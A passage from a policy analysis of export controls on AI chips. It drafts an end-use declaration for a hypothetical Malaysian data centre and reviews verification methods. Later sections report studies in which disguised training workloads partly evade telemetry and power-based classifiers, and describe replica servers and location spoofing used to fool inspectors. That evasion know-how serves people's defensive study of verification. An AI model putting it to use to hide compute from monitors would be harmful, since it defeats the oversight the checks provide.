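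But statisticians designed these industry codes to measure economies. A company generally gets one code for its main activity, which may be unrelated to its use of the chips. In ISIC's fourth revision, data hosting has a single class, so thousands of operators with very different customers share a code. The defence class covers government activities, so a private contractor that writes targeting software would probably appear under computer programming.

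A list made for the purpose can be much shorter, because it only needs to separate users whom officials would treat differently:

- private business
- university or public research body
- civil government
- armed forces, intelligence service or police, or a company working for them on this project
- unknown.

The form would class both a bank and a shoe retailer as private businesses, since no rule would give them different permissions. An official would review users in the fourth group, as well as those marked "unknown" until the operator found out which group they belonged to. A university or civil agency with no sensitive work could get the lightest reporting conditions. The operator would also copy each user's industry code, but only to check the declared sector.

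India's foreign-trade directorate, DGFT, asks an open question in its *Application Form for Export of SCOMET Items Including Software and Technology* (2022). The end user of dual-use goods transferred within a corporate group describes the "nature of usual business", with "manufacturer or research" as examples. This question gives an official reading one file some background, but it would be hard to apply consistently across thousands of declarations.

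#### Conglomerates and state-linked firms

A conglomerate may sell insurance, build ships and make missiles. Its main industry code might be for insurance even if the shipbuilders use the chips. The operator should name the business unit that will use the chips, that unit's sector, and the group's ultimate parent.

The unit's sector is relevant to how risky its work is, while the location of its parent's headquarters can trigger a US licence requirement whatever the work is. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to trace "ultimate beneficial ownership", meaning the people or bodies at the top of the chain of companies. An operator would need to do similar tracing to answer the question about the parent honestly.

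A general question about state ownership would be too broad. It would cover both a telephone company in which a public pension fund holds shares and a laboratory belonging to a defence ministry. Under the US headquarters test, private and state-owned Chinese companies face the same licence requirement, so the question would not change that result. A narrower question would change it, so the form should ask whether a military, intelligence or police body owns part of the user, appoints any of its directors or pays for the work. If the answer is yes, the filing would go to an official.

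Some officials would object that in certain countries the state can direct any company, whoever owns it. This is a serious objection, but no company can usefully address it by answering questions on a form. A rule based on the parent company's country deals with it better, and the form already collects that information.

### Sensitive domains

The list of sensitive domains should start with uses that governments already restrict. The January 2026 certificate lists nuclear, missile, chemical, biological, military and military-intelligence uses. It omits surveillance and hacking, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave surveillance as a reason for the chip controls in 2023, and named cyber-espionage and "targeted cyber-disruption" as threats in November 2026. Adding surveillance and hacking, and counting military intelligence under "military", gives seven domains: nuclear, missile,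 chemical, biological, military, cyber and surveillance.

BIS also listed "algorithmic theft" among the threats. No applicant will declare planned theft by ticking a box, so the undertaking that the applicant signs should include a promise not to commit it.

A plain yes-or-no question about weapons has the same weakness, because nearly all applicants, honest or dishonest, will answer no. The answer is still useful to a prosecutor, who may find it easier to prove a false statement than what someone computed. India takes this approach in the certificate that DGFT issues, in which the end user promises that the goods will serve civil purposes only and, in most cases, that it will not change the use without the government's consent. The scheme should include a similar promise, along with a graded question that lets honest applicants give an informative answer.

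| Answer for each domain | Factual test | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| None | No user works in the field | Nothing further to answer |
| Civil work in the field | Civil bodies pay for the work and receive the results | The operator adds a short description and may get extra conditions |
| Work for a security body | Armed forces, an intelligence service, police or a weapons maker pays or receives the results, but the work is not for a weapon or an operation | An official reviews this use and considers which country the body belongs to |
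| Weapon or operation | The work helps to design or use a weapon, break into systems without permission, or track people for a state | The general authorisation is not available |

Grading also has a problem, because applicants choose their own grade. If the options were "low risk", "medium risk" and "high risk", most companies would sincerely choose "low risk". The tests above use facts that leave records, such as who pays and who gets the results. Applicants can still lie about these facts, but honest applicants do not have to judge how dangerous their own work is.

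As with the duty to file, size should not affect which questions the form asks. Avellar and Grunewald note that some of the most worrying uses, including developing weapons of mass destruction, may not need an exceptional amount of computing. Even half a percent of the Johor data centre is about 20 H100s running all year.

### Borderline cases

Drug discovery is civil work in the chemical and biological fields. A company that trains a model to predict which molecules are poisonous, so that it can discard them, has also made a tool for finding poisons. Predicting toxicity is a normal part of the business, so requiring every drug company to get individual licences would be excessive. It would help if the form then asked whether the work involves any chemical or organism on an export-control list. If it does, the project would go to an official. Otherwise the general authorisation would stay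 in place, perhaps on condition that the company restrict access to the finished model.

In security testing, a company hires people to break into its own systems to find weak points. The methods are much the same as a criminal's, so the code alone may not show which answer to give on the form, but permission does. If the owner of each system has agreed to the test in writing, the answer is "civil work in the field", and if the customer is an intelligence service, it is "work for a security body". A harder example is a company that trains a model to find unknown flaws in popular software. No single owner can give permission for that, and the company could report the flaws or sell them, so the form should ask who will receive them.

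Weather modelling is mostly harmless, but armed forces also need forecasts, and a large computer can simulate both the atmosphere and weapons. Governments earlier addressed this problem with safeguard plans for supercomputers. A public forecast that an air force reads should count as "none", because otherwise every weather service would have to declare military work. A forecast that a navy commissions for its own ships counts as work for a security body. If the operator later uses the same chips to simulate a missile's flight, it has to file again.

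A civil university with defence contracts is the hardest of these cases. Its physics department may study batteries with army money while its linguists use the same cluster to study old manuscripts. If the university answers for the whole institution, its defence contracts would burden the linguists. If it answers only for the projects on the declared chips, it can move the army's work to another computer and report no defence work. The second approach is still better because the declaration is about particular chips, but the narrower question about ownership and funding should cover the project's staff as well as its budget. An official would then notice a battery project that has civil funding but an army laboratory as a partner.

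### Questions to leave out

Officials tend to add questions because the information might be useful one day, but each question takes time to answer and to read. For an operator's declaration, the drafters could cut the Malaysian form's questions about the carrier's name and tracking number, which customs uses elsewhere but which are irrelevant to chips already installed. They could also cut the company website. The long security plan from the American data-centre programme should be required only for the operator's initial approval, where it can affect the decision.

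One argument against tying every question to a decision is that if operators know which answers lead to more scrutiny, some will shape their answers to avoid it. But companies can only use a general authorisation if the government publishes its conditions, so the consequences would be public anyway. Factual questions, and categories without an easy alternative label, reduce the problem but don't remove it.

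### A specimen declaration for Johor

The Johor operator might complete the form as follows. The customers, their shares and the scheme's filing limits are invented, but the threshold in section 744.24 is law. Details of individual customers would go in an annex.

| Question | Answer | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Site | One data centre in Johor, Malaysia; the operator's parent is Malaysian | Which location and ownership rules apply |
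| Chips | 4,096 Nvidia H100s, 64.8 million TPP | Above 12 million TPP, so the operator must file |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2027; 35.9 million chip-hours | Sets the base for the shares below |
| Training | 20%, or 7.2 million chip-hours | The operator must state its largest job |
| Largest training job | About 10^24 operations | Below the assumed limit of 10^26, so no individual licence on this ground |
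| Running models | 45%, or 16.1 million chip-hours | Standard conditions |
| Commercial recommenders | 5%, or 1.8 million chip-hours, for an online shop | Outside the US remote-access licence requirement |
| Simulation and other computing | 15%, or 5.4 million chip-hours, for weather and sea forecasts | The operator must answer for any military use |
| Unassigned | 15%, or 5.4 million chip-hours | The operator must file again before using it |
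| Sectors of users | Private business 70%, university 15%, unassigned 15% | No user is itself a security body |
| Customers with a parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau | One group, with at most 614 chips at once, or 9.7 million TPP | Above the 3 million filing level, below the 12 million US licence threshold |
| Security body as owner, appointer of directors or funder | Yes: the Malaysian navy funds one university project | An official reviews the project |
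| Chemical and biological domains | Civil work in the field: a drug company, with no listed substances or organisms | The operator adds a description; conditions may apply |
| Military domain | Work for a security body: sea forecasts for the Malaysian navy, 0.5% of chip-hours | The same review covers this answer |
| Nuclear, missile, cyber and surveillance domains | None | Nothing further to answer |
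| Undertaking | The exporter signs for the chips and address, the operator for the uses and customers | Each is liable for a false answer in its own part |

The recommender line accounts for only 5%, but it could affect when the operator needs a US licence. Suppose all of that work belongs to the Chinese-owned tenant, and BIS lets operators subtract it from the tenant's total. That total would fall by about 205 chips, to 409 chips and 6.5 million TPP. The tenant could then grow to 962 chips, instead of 757, before the operator needed a licence. This would give the tenant a reason to describe as much of its work as possible as shopping recommendations.

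Only the navy's forecasts, which use the equivalent of about 20 chips, need an official's attention before the operator can rely on a general authorisation for everything on the form. The official could approve them, or exclude them and let the rest of the data centre proceed. The university could also move the forecasts to its own small computer, but it would still have to declare them if the scheme covered that computer.

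## Declaring for customers who rent the computers

To complete the specimen form, the Johor operator had to state what its customers would compute over a whole year. Many operators could not do that honestly. They rent out chips by the hour, a customer who trains a model this week may run one next week, and the company that pays the bill may be reselling the access.

Suppose the private businesses on the Johor form include a reseller in Singapore. It rents 410 chips, a tenth of those in the building, and sublets them by the hour to about sixty customers. The operator knows the reseller's name and how many chips it rents, but has never heard of most of its customers.

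### Who knows what

In guidance on its now-rescinded January 2025 scheme for approved data centres, BIS recognised that different companies may own the building, guard it, own the chips, control the logins and use the computing. Each company has different information about the data centre.

| Party | What it usually knows | What it usually doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Whose servers are in the hall, how much power they draw, who enters | Who uses the servers remotely |
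| Chip owner, which may be a finance company | Models, serial numbers, terms of the lease | Who the users are and what they compute |
| Cloud provider | Who holds each account, how many chips they use and for how long | What a job is for; who a reseller's customers are |
| Reseller | Its own customers' names and payments | What those customers compute, or whether they resell too |
| Tenant doing the work | The workload and its purpose | How much computing its sister companies rent elsewhere |

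The Johor operator is landlord, chip owner and cloud provider, so it knows more than most data centre companies. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* warns that companies providing only floor space and electricity may no longer be safe in treating export law as their customers' problem, because US controls follow the chips indefinitely. A foreign landlord could be liable for restricted chips or sanctioned users in its building, even if they arrived through a sub-tenant. Civil penalties can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

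BIS told applicants in 2025 that the chip owner should apply. That is reasonable for questions about hardware, but the cloud provider is better placed than a leasing company to answer questions about use, and the tenant is better placed than either.

### When renting counts as exporting

The 2009 BIS opinion left rented computing outside the export regulations. The law firm Wiley writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS treated software similarly. A company could let foreigners use a program on an American server without exporting anything, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

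Under the November 2026 rule, renting out computers is still not an export, but some rentals now require a licence. A Brazilian bank can rent any number of H100s in Johor without triggering the remote-access control, but if a Chinese retailer rents more than the threshold of 12 million TPP, the operator needs a licence.

Operators that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise, in the rule's words, they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about whether such earlier arrangements were legal are contestable, so an operator that stops in time may still have a dispute with BIS over its past arrangements.

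Congress may go further with the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to remote access. According to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026), foreign entities would need a licence from BIS to reach controlled items through a cloud network or similar system. BIS could then regulate a rental directly, without having to find a chip that someone had exported or put to a new use, and would have a firmer basis for requiring declarations from tenants. Supporters such as FDD Action, in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), say the bill closes a "dangerous loophole".

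The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, as The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* records, and the Senate referred it to its banking committee. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* lists the bill as currently in committee. If it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

In January 2024 BIS proposed an earlier rule for cloud companies. It would have required American providers to verify who their foreign customers were, much as banks do, and to make their foreign resellers run the same checks. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal rested on a 2021 executive order about malicious hacking and on President Biden's 2023 order on AI. BIS had not finished the rule by January 2025, when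 the new president revoked the 2023 order on his first day in office. That removed much of the basis for the AI reports but left the 2021 order in place. No final rule is known to have followed. Even if BIS had adopted the rule, it would not have covered the Johor operator unless the operator resold an American provider's services.

The AI Diffusion Rule, also rescinded, addressed rentals by controlling the weights of some very large models, which a customer might take away. BIS added a warning sign to its guidance for providers that helped train such a model for a company from outside a list of favoured countries, because the customer could easily send the weights abroad. Trade Compliance Resource Hub advised providers in some of these cases to ask whether the customer meant to export the model, and to apply for a licence if one was required. Providers that failed to do this risked having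 aided a violation. The question would have been useful in Johor, where models can be sent abroad within an afternoon even though the chips used to train them may stay for years.

### What an operator must find out now

The "robust due diligence" that the Bureau of Industry and Security now requires of data centres and chip exporters mostly means checking who the customer is and who owns it. An operator could trace every parent company correctly without learning whether a tenant was training a language model or forecasting rainfall. It would need to know the tenant's workload if it wanted to use the exclusion for recommender systems.

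The reseller shows why even the ownership question is difficult. The Chinese group on the Johor form rents 614 chips directly, or 9.7 million TPP. Suppose that one of the reseller's sixty customers is a sister company in the same group, and that it rents 150 chips:

(614 + 150) × 15,832 ≈ 12.1 million TPP

The group is now over the threshold. The operator's accounts show only a Chinese tenant safely below it and an unremarkable firm from Singapore, but the rule covers indirect access, so the operator needs a licence if it has "knowledge" of the arrangement. Knowledge includes being aware that the arrangement is highly probable, so an operator that never asked the reseller about its customers could not count on ignorance as a defence, particularly if there were other warning signs.

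Intermediaries can be much bigger than this one. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a company under scrutiny from US policymakers, and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

### Three ways to fill the gap

#### The operator declares categories of tenant

The operator could group its customers and describe each group. For Johor, one line might read "private businesses with no parent in an arms-embargoed country, each renting fewer than 50 chips, mostly running models".

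Because use changes weekly, the operator should declare maximums instead of forecasts. It might state that training will take no more than 30% of the chips at any time, and file again only if it wants to raise that limit. Customers could then switch between jobs all year without making the declaration false. To stay within the limit, the operator would ask each customer to state the workload when ordering, and refuse or delay orders that would take training above 30%.

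This takes little effort, and for customers who rent four chips for a weekend it is probably the only practical method. But the operator is signing for things it knows only from its customers, and a category hides unusual members. The reseller and all sixty of its customers would fit into "private businesses".

#### Each large tenant declares for itself

Alternatively, any tenant above a certain size could file its own declaration with the authority. At the reporting level suggested earlier (3 million TPP, or 190 H100s), this rule would cover the Chinese tenant, the reseller and perhaps a university.

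The person who signs would then know the purpose of the work. The authority could add up what one group rents from several operators, which no single operator can do. A tenant could also keep its plans from the operator, which matters when the operator is a cloud company that trains competing models.

The authority may have no power over a tenant in another country, so it would have to act through the operator. It could issue a receipt for each tenant's declaration and forbid operators to provide more than 190 chips to a customer without a receipt. A dishonest tenant could still stay under the limit by opening several accounts through front companies. Also, a reseller large enough to have to file a declaration does not know what its customers are computing.

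#### Contracts pass the duty down

The operator could instead write the duty into its contracts and require each customer to impose it on its own customers. Greenberg Traurig recommends several such terms to landlords. The customer warrants that it complies with US law and agrees to cover the landlord's losses if it doesn't. It certifies that it will not use the service for military or surveillance AI, and renews the certificate periodically. The landlord gets a right to audit and may end the contract after a breach, preferably with the remaining rent due at once.

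The AI Diffusion Rule used a version of this. According to Hogan Lovells, some final recipients also had to certify that they would not sell cloud access outside the favoured countries.

Contracts can bind a sub-tenant in a country where the authority has no reach, but they are a much weaker source of information. If a warranty is false, the operator is entitled to compensation, but a reseller with no assets can't pay, and an operator that earns rent from a customer has little reason to look for a breach. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) recommends such certificates as a baseline but cautions that recent enforcement cases show they do not outweigh other evidence that they are false. Its advice concerns the January 2026 certifications for sales to China, but the same reasoning applies to a reseller's signature.

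#### A combination for Johor

Large tenants should declare for themselves because their answers matter most and there are few of them. The operator can declare for small tenants by category. For resellers, a contract works well if it sets a number.

Beyond the chips the Chinese group rents directly, the operator can supply it with another 143 before reaching the 758th. The operator could therefore require the reseller to rent no more than 143 chips in total to customers with a parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Even if all of those customers belonged to the group, it could not exceed 757 chips, and the operator would not need to know their names. If the reseller supplied another reseller, it could pass on part of its allowance, say 40 chips, and keep the other 103.

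The sister company's 150 chips come to only 2.4 million TPP, which is below the 3 million reporting level. Resellers should therefore report every customer with such a parent to the authority, whatever the customer's size. They can report the rest by category, except for customers large enough to file for themselves. The Singapore firm would have to investigate the owners of sixty companies, which would take time and might drive some customers away. But it chose to sell computing to companies it didn't know, and nobody else in the chain can check them.

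### Keeping the answers confidential

A declaration could reveal a good deal to a competitor. The size of a company's largest training job reveals something about its next model, and a sudden rise in the number of chips it rents may signal a product launch. Operators also treat their customer lists as trade secrets.

The 2018 Act already protects licence applications from public release unless the US Commerce Secretary decides that release is in the national interest. A declaration under a general authorisation is not clearly a licence application, so the scheme's rules should explicitly extend the same protection to it. For comments on the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security lets companies file a confidential version with a public one if they mark the secret pages and cite the law that allows them to withhold the information. Declarations could work the same way if the government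 wanted to publish anything from them.

Personal data is easier to handle because the authority needs little of it. The customer file that Avellar and Grunewald propose includes the names of directors and large shareholders. An operator can keep those names and provide them if an official asks. The declaration names only companies and the person who signs, and a freelance researcher renting one chip would appear in it only as part of a category.

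Foreign law can be a harder obstacle. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. It may be arguable whether that ban covers an export-control form, but a cautious Chinese parent company might refuse to send its ownership records to Washington. Filing with the Malaysian authorities could help, and a Malaysian legal duty to file would give the operator a better basis for disclosing customer data than a request from an American agency. If the tenant still cannot answer, the form should let it say so, and the authority should then require an individual licence. Otherwise, any government could exempt its companies from the scheme by passing a secrecy law.

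#### Ranges, totals and sealed annexes

The main form can leave out much of the detail and use ranges, provided they are divided at the levels that affect a decision: under 3 million TPP, 3 to 12 million, and above 12 million. A range of 10 to 15 million would not show whether the operator needed a licence. If two operators each report "3 to 12 million" for the same group, however, its total could be between 6 and 24 million. The authority therefore needs exact figures for large customers and for those with a parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, even if nobody else sees them, but totals are enough for small tenants.

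Project descriptions and sub-tenants' contracts could go in a sealed annex, which the operator or an independent auditor holds and the authority opens only for a stated reason, such as a contradiction in the filings. To stop the operator from rewriting the annex unnoticed, the authority could ask for its cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from the file. Changing a single word produces a different hash, and the hash does not reveal the text. The operator should add a long random number to the file first, because otherwise somebody could guess the text of a short annex and check each guess against the hash.

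An annex cannot include any information that determines which authorisation applies. For example, the drug company in Johor could seal the names of the molecules it is studying, but it has to say openly whether any of them is on a control list.

### Customers who go elsewhere

Operators will object that if they ask about parent companies, workloads and purposes, customers will rent from a provider that asks only for a credit card. The operator would then lose income, and the authority could no longer track the customer. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025), which represents the US chip industry, made a broader complaint of this kind when it wrote that the AI Diffusion Rule relied on inaccurate data and "risks undermining U.S. leadership". But the SIA was objecting to a worldwide licensing system, and asking large tenants a few questions would be a much smaller burden.

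The objection is strongest if one country acts alone. If Malaysia required a form and Indonesia did not, some customers would move to Indonesia. The objection is weaker if the duty is attached to the chip, as under the November rule, which applies to covered chips wherever the data centre is. The Bureau of Industry and Security has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements for chips. A customer who wanted to avoid declaring would then have to find a provider willing to break the rules or one whose chips are outside US law, and may get worse service from either.

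Large customers also find it harder to change provider than small ones do. Someone renting eight chips can switch quickly, which is another reason to ask small tenants very little. A company renting 600 chips has to find the same capacity elsewhere, move its data and perhaps pay to leave its contract. If it leaves anyway as soon as the operator asks who owns it, the operator should report that to the authority. The company may have an innocent reason to refuse, such as the secrecy laws above, but the authority could watch for its name in other operators' filings.

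Some customers may prefer a provider that asks how they will use the computers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says that investors, lenders and major tenants increasingly expect data centres to document how they control the use of their chips. The firm has an interest in saying so because it sells this kind of advice, but a bank financing a data centre does have good reason to worry about losing the next delivery of chips. A tenant with something to hide would not prefer such a provider, and if it stays, it may lie on the form.

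## Checking whether a declaration is true

The Johor operator declares on its form that 4,096 chips are at one address, that certain companies use them, and that those companies do certain kinds of work. An inspector can test the first claim by finding the chips. Testing the second requires company records, which may be out of date or designed to mislead. The third is the hardest to test, because a chip does much the same arithmetic whatever the result is used for.

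### Ten methods and their ratings

Avellar and Grunewald reviewed ten methods that they think officials, exporters or approved auditors could introduce within about a year. They rated each for maturity, effectiveness and how much access it needs to the company's premises or records.

| Claim | Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where | Tracing chips through export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
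| Where | On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Where | Inspection by fixed video cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Where | Live video tour directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Where | Random requests to send in a chip | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Where | Location from signal delay | Novel | High | Not invasive |
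| Who | Enhanced know-your-customer (KYC) checks | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Who | Audits of those checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| What for | Comparison with the customer's line of business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| What for | Audits of computing capacity provided to customers | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

To rate effectiveness, the two researchers imagined three kinds of cheat: a state-linked body with plenty of money, a company buying through shell firms, and a broker set up to resell chips to forbidden buyers. "High" means that all three would find the method difficult to evade, "medium" that a sophisticated cheat can get round it, and "low" that a moderately resourced one could defeat it alone. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, not detection rates, as they did not test the methods. Two of the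 three methods rated "high" have never been used for export controls. The ranking is still informative, because all three methods rated "high" test location, and neither test of use is rated above "medium".

### Where the chips are

The cheapest check is to trace a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records. It works best on direct sales by American companies, since US officials may not be able to see a foreign reseller's records. Cheats can also forge the papers.

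The authority can check the chips themselves by requesting the return of a random sample. It picks serial numbers from a registry, and the operator has 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. Data centres already swap out broken chips, so this should not disrupt them much. But the registry would have to exist first, and embassy staff would need secure storage and enough training to recognise a replica or a swapped serial number.

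A small sample can reveal a large diversion. Suppose that a tenth of the Johor chips have secretly left the building and the authority asks for 20 at random. The chance that it asks for at least one missing chip is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

If only 1% of the chips have gone, the chance falls to about 18%.

The third highly rated method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, so another machine cannot easily answer for it. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets its answer within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. An answer from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

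A fast answer is much better evidence of a chip's location than a slow one, which proves little because a busy network or a deliberate detour could have delayed it. However, Avellar and Grunewald warn that a cheat could make a chip seem closer than it is by using private fibre, if the rule assumes ordinary internet speeds, or by taking over the server that does the timing. The method also cannot distinguish Johor from Singapore, which is just across the water, or locate a chip still in a crate. Avellar and Grunewald cite modest cost estimates of under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Engineers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own.

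A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make the Commerce Secretary require location checks on exported advanced chips, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law. Signal delay would be one option. Avellar and Grunewald report that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026, after which it still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. Like the Remote Access Security Act, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027.

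### Replica servers

On-site inspection is the oldest of these methods, and American officials used it to check on exported supercomputers in the 1990s. A criminal case from 2026 suggests that its "high" rating depends on what the inspectors do during the visit.

In March, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips to China (Freifeld 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). According to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*, prosecutors say the defendants put thousands of non-working replicas in warehouses where a customer was supposedly storing the servers it had bought. They allegedly did this for an inspection by Super Micro's own compliance team, and prepared the replicas again when Commerce Department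 officials planned a visit. Avellar and Grunewald, citing the indictment, add that the replicas carried manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

Most of this has not been tested in court. One defendant, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods out of the US, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Super Micro's co-founder denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). The third defendant, a manager in Taiwan, was a fugitive when Fortune (2026) reported the arrests. Super Micro said in a March 2026 statement that it was not a defendant.

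If the allegations are right, an inspector who compared the stickers with the purchase records could have found a perfect match. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers only for screening, then authenticating a sample of chips while they are switched on. An empty box with a convincing sticker can't produce a signature from an H100's secret key. Inspectors should also make at least some visits unannounced, because filling a warehouse with replicas takes time.

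Visits can also miss sites that the operator never declared, and better technique doesn't fix this. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities, and it missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Similarly, an inspector can confirm that 4,096 chips are in Johor without learning that the operator has another, undeclared building. To find that building, officials would need other sources, such as sales records, electricity data or an employee willing to talk.

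### Who uses them

To check the second claim, a company collects the customer file described earlier and searches the US government's restricted lists for the names in it. These lists include the Entity List, which covers organisations that can receive controlled goods only under a licence, and the list of military end users. Software can also search company filings for owners the customer has not mentioned, but it will miss a shell company that its database doesn't cover.

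An audit then tests whether the company did these checks. In Avellar and Grunewald's proposed version, a government platform would also compare the reports with licences and shipment records, and flag any large buyer missing from the reports. Otherwise, a seller could avoid questions about a customer by not reporting it.

Both methods are rated "medium" because a carefully built front company can pass them. They also describe the customer only on the day of the check, and a company can change hands a month later. In Johor, an auditor could choose ten of the reseller's sixty customers at random and trace their owners from scratch. If the reseller had recorded the wrong parent for two of the ten, the authority would have good reason to examine the other fifty.

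### What they are for

#### Comparing the declaration with the business

This method has three steps:

1. The customer signs Avellar and Grunewald's end-use declaration, described earlier.
2. An approved auditor compares this with company registries, annual reports and accounts. Local auditors are best placed to do so, because some countries' records are hard to get and a customer could supply false copies.
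3. The auditor sends a standard form to the authority, confirming that the use fits the business or explaining why it doesn't.

A firm that declares weather forecasting but has three employees, no income and 400 rented chips would stand out, as would a small biology laboratory with an enormous computing bill. But the auditor tests only whether the declared use is plausible. A drug company has good reason to train models on toxic molecules, and its accounts would look the same if one team were designing poisons. A state could also buy a real company whose business already explains the chips. Avellar and Grunewald therefore rate the method "low" and recommend it mainly for countries where diversion is less likely, or alongside other checks. It costs little and would catch careless false declarations, so the authority should use it on every large customer, but should not treat a pass as proof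 that the declaration is true.

#### Auditing how much computing each customer got

The second method starts from the provider's own accounts:

1. The cloud provider gathers its billing records and the logs that show which chips each customer had and when. It adds data on how hard the chips worked, if it has any.
2. It calculates each customer's total operations with the formula given earlier. If it did not measure utilisation, it assumes a standard figure or estimates one from power use.
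3. It adds up all the jobs and checks them against the total chip-hours it billed.
4. It reports the totals to the authority or an auditor twice a year, with the records behind them.

Suppose the Johor operator declared that its Chinese-owned tenant never has more than 614 chips, but billed it for 3.6 million chip-hours in six months. Half a year has about 4,380 hours, so the tenant must have had 822 chips on average, or 13 million TPP. The operator would have broken its declaration and exceeded the US threshold of 12 million TPP. If the bill had matched 614 chips, the auditor would still need the logs, because the tenant could have had more than 614 in some months and fewer in others. A dishonest operator could falsify both the bill and the logs, but it would have to keep them consistent with its bank statements and its customer's accounts.

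This audit measures quantity, so it says nothing direct about purpose. Sometimes quantity is enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre accounts for enough of its chip-hours to show that too few remain for a violation. On the specimen form, a training job above 10^26 operations would need an individual licence. An H100 running at 40% of its 8-bit peak would contribute about 2.85 × 10^18 operations an hour, so that job would take

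10^26 ÷ (2.85 × 10^18) ≈ 35.1 million chip-hours

The whole building has only 35.9 million chip-hours in a year. An auditor who confirms that 3% of them went on other work has ruled out a job that large in Johor, at least at that utilisation. (At 60% utilisation, the auditor would have to account for about 35%.) But a job of 10^24 operations needs just 1% of the year's chip-hours, so an auditor could rule it out only by accounting for almost all of them.

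### Recognising a workload from outside

Researchers have tried to find out what a chip is doing without reading the customer's data. Some have trained classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories, on data such as the MIT Supercloud collection. Ansari reports that these classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. According to *Developing a Series of AI Challenges* (2022), the MIT collection includes chip activity, memory use, temperatures and the scheduler's log of jobs, all from a cluster with Nvidia's older V100 chips. The cluster's users were not trying to hide anything. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that no published study gave the false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Several papers have since measured false alarms, and most also tested detection against people who cheat.

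#### When a tenant might be lying

An operator that suspects a tenant's declaration is false can read the chips' built-in counters for power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine such signals once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly labelled about 3% of the other work as training. It also worked on chip models it had not been trained on.

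The researchers then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to detect them. In the last round, the hypothetical cheat had a copy of the classifier and trained only while the copy gave a low probability of training. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% for disguises of this kind that the classifier had not been trained on. Training across several chips was much harder to hide. At least 99.6% of it was detected, which is encouraging because large models need many chips.

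These results assume that the counter readings are genuine. A tenant usually can't alter them, but an operator controls the software that reads the counters and could send the authority figures from an earlier day. Rahman and Tajdari say that monitoring an operator would require tamper-resistant hardware.

#### When the operator might be lying

For that reason, others have taken measurements from outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. Using five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished between training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on language models that were not in its training data. Training is recognisable largely because the chip briefly draws less power at the end of each round, when the model's weights are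 updated.

The classifier detected training under three of the four disguises at least 99% of the time, though it had not been trained on them. The fourth disguise mixed small updates to a few weights with a lot of ordinary use of the model. The classifier detected this one 48% to 88% of the time, and adding a rule that looked for the brief dip in power raised that to at least 98%. All four disguises slowed training, by 28% to 69%.

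In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested the idea closest to this scheme. His program learned only what the declared work looked like and flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. On one H200, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

That false-alarm rate is very uncertain for a busy chip, because the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of the 8.8 hours. Even at one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, Johor's 4,096 chips would produce about 465 an hour, unless the program combined the readings from many chips.

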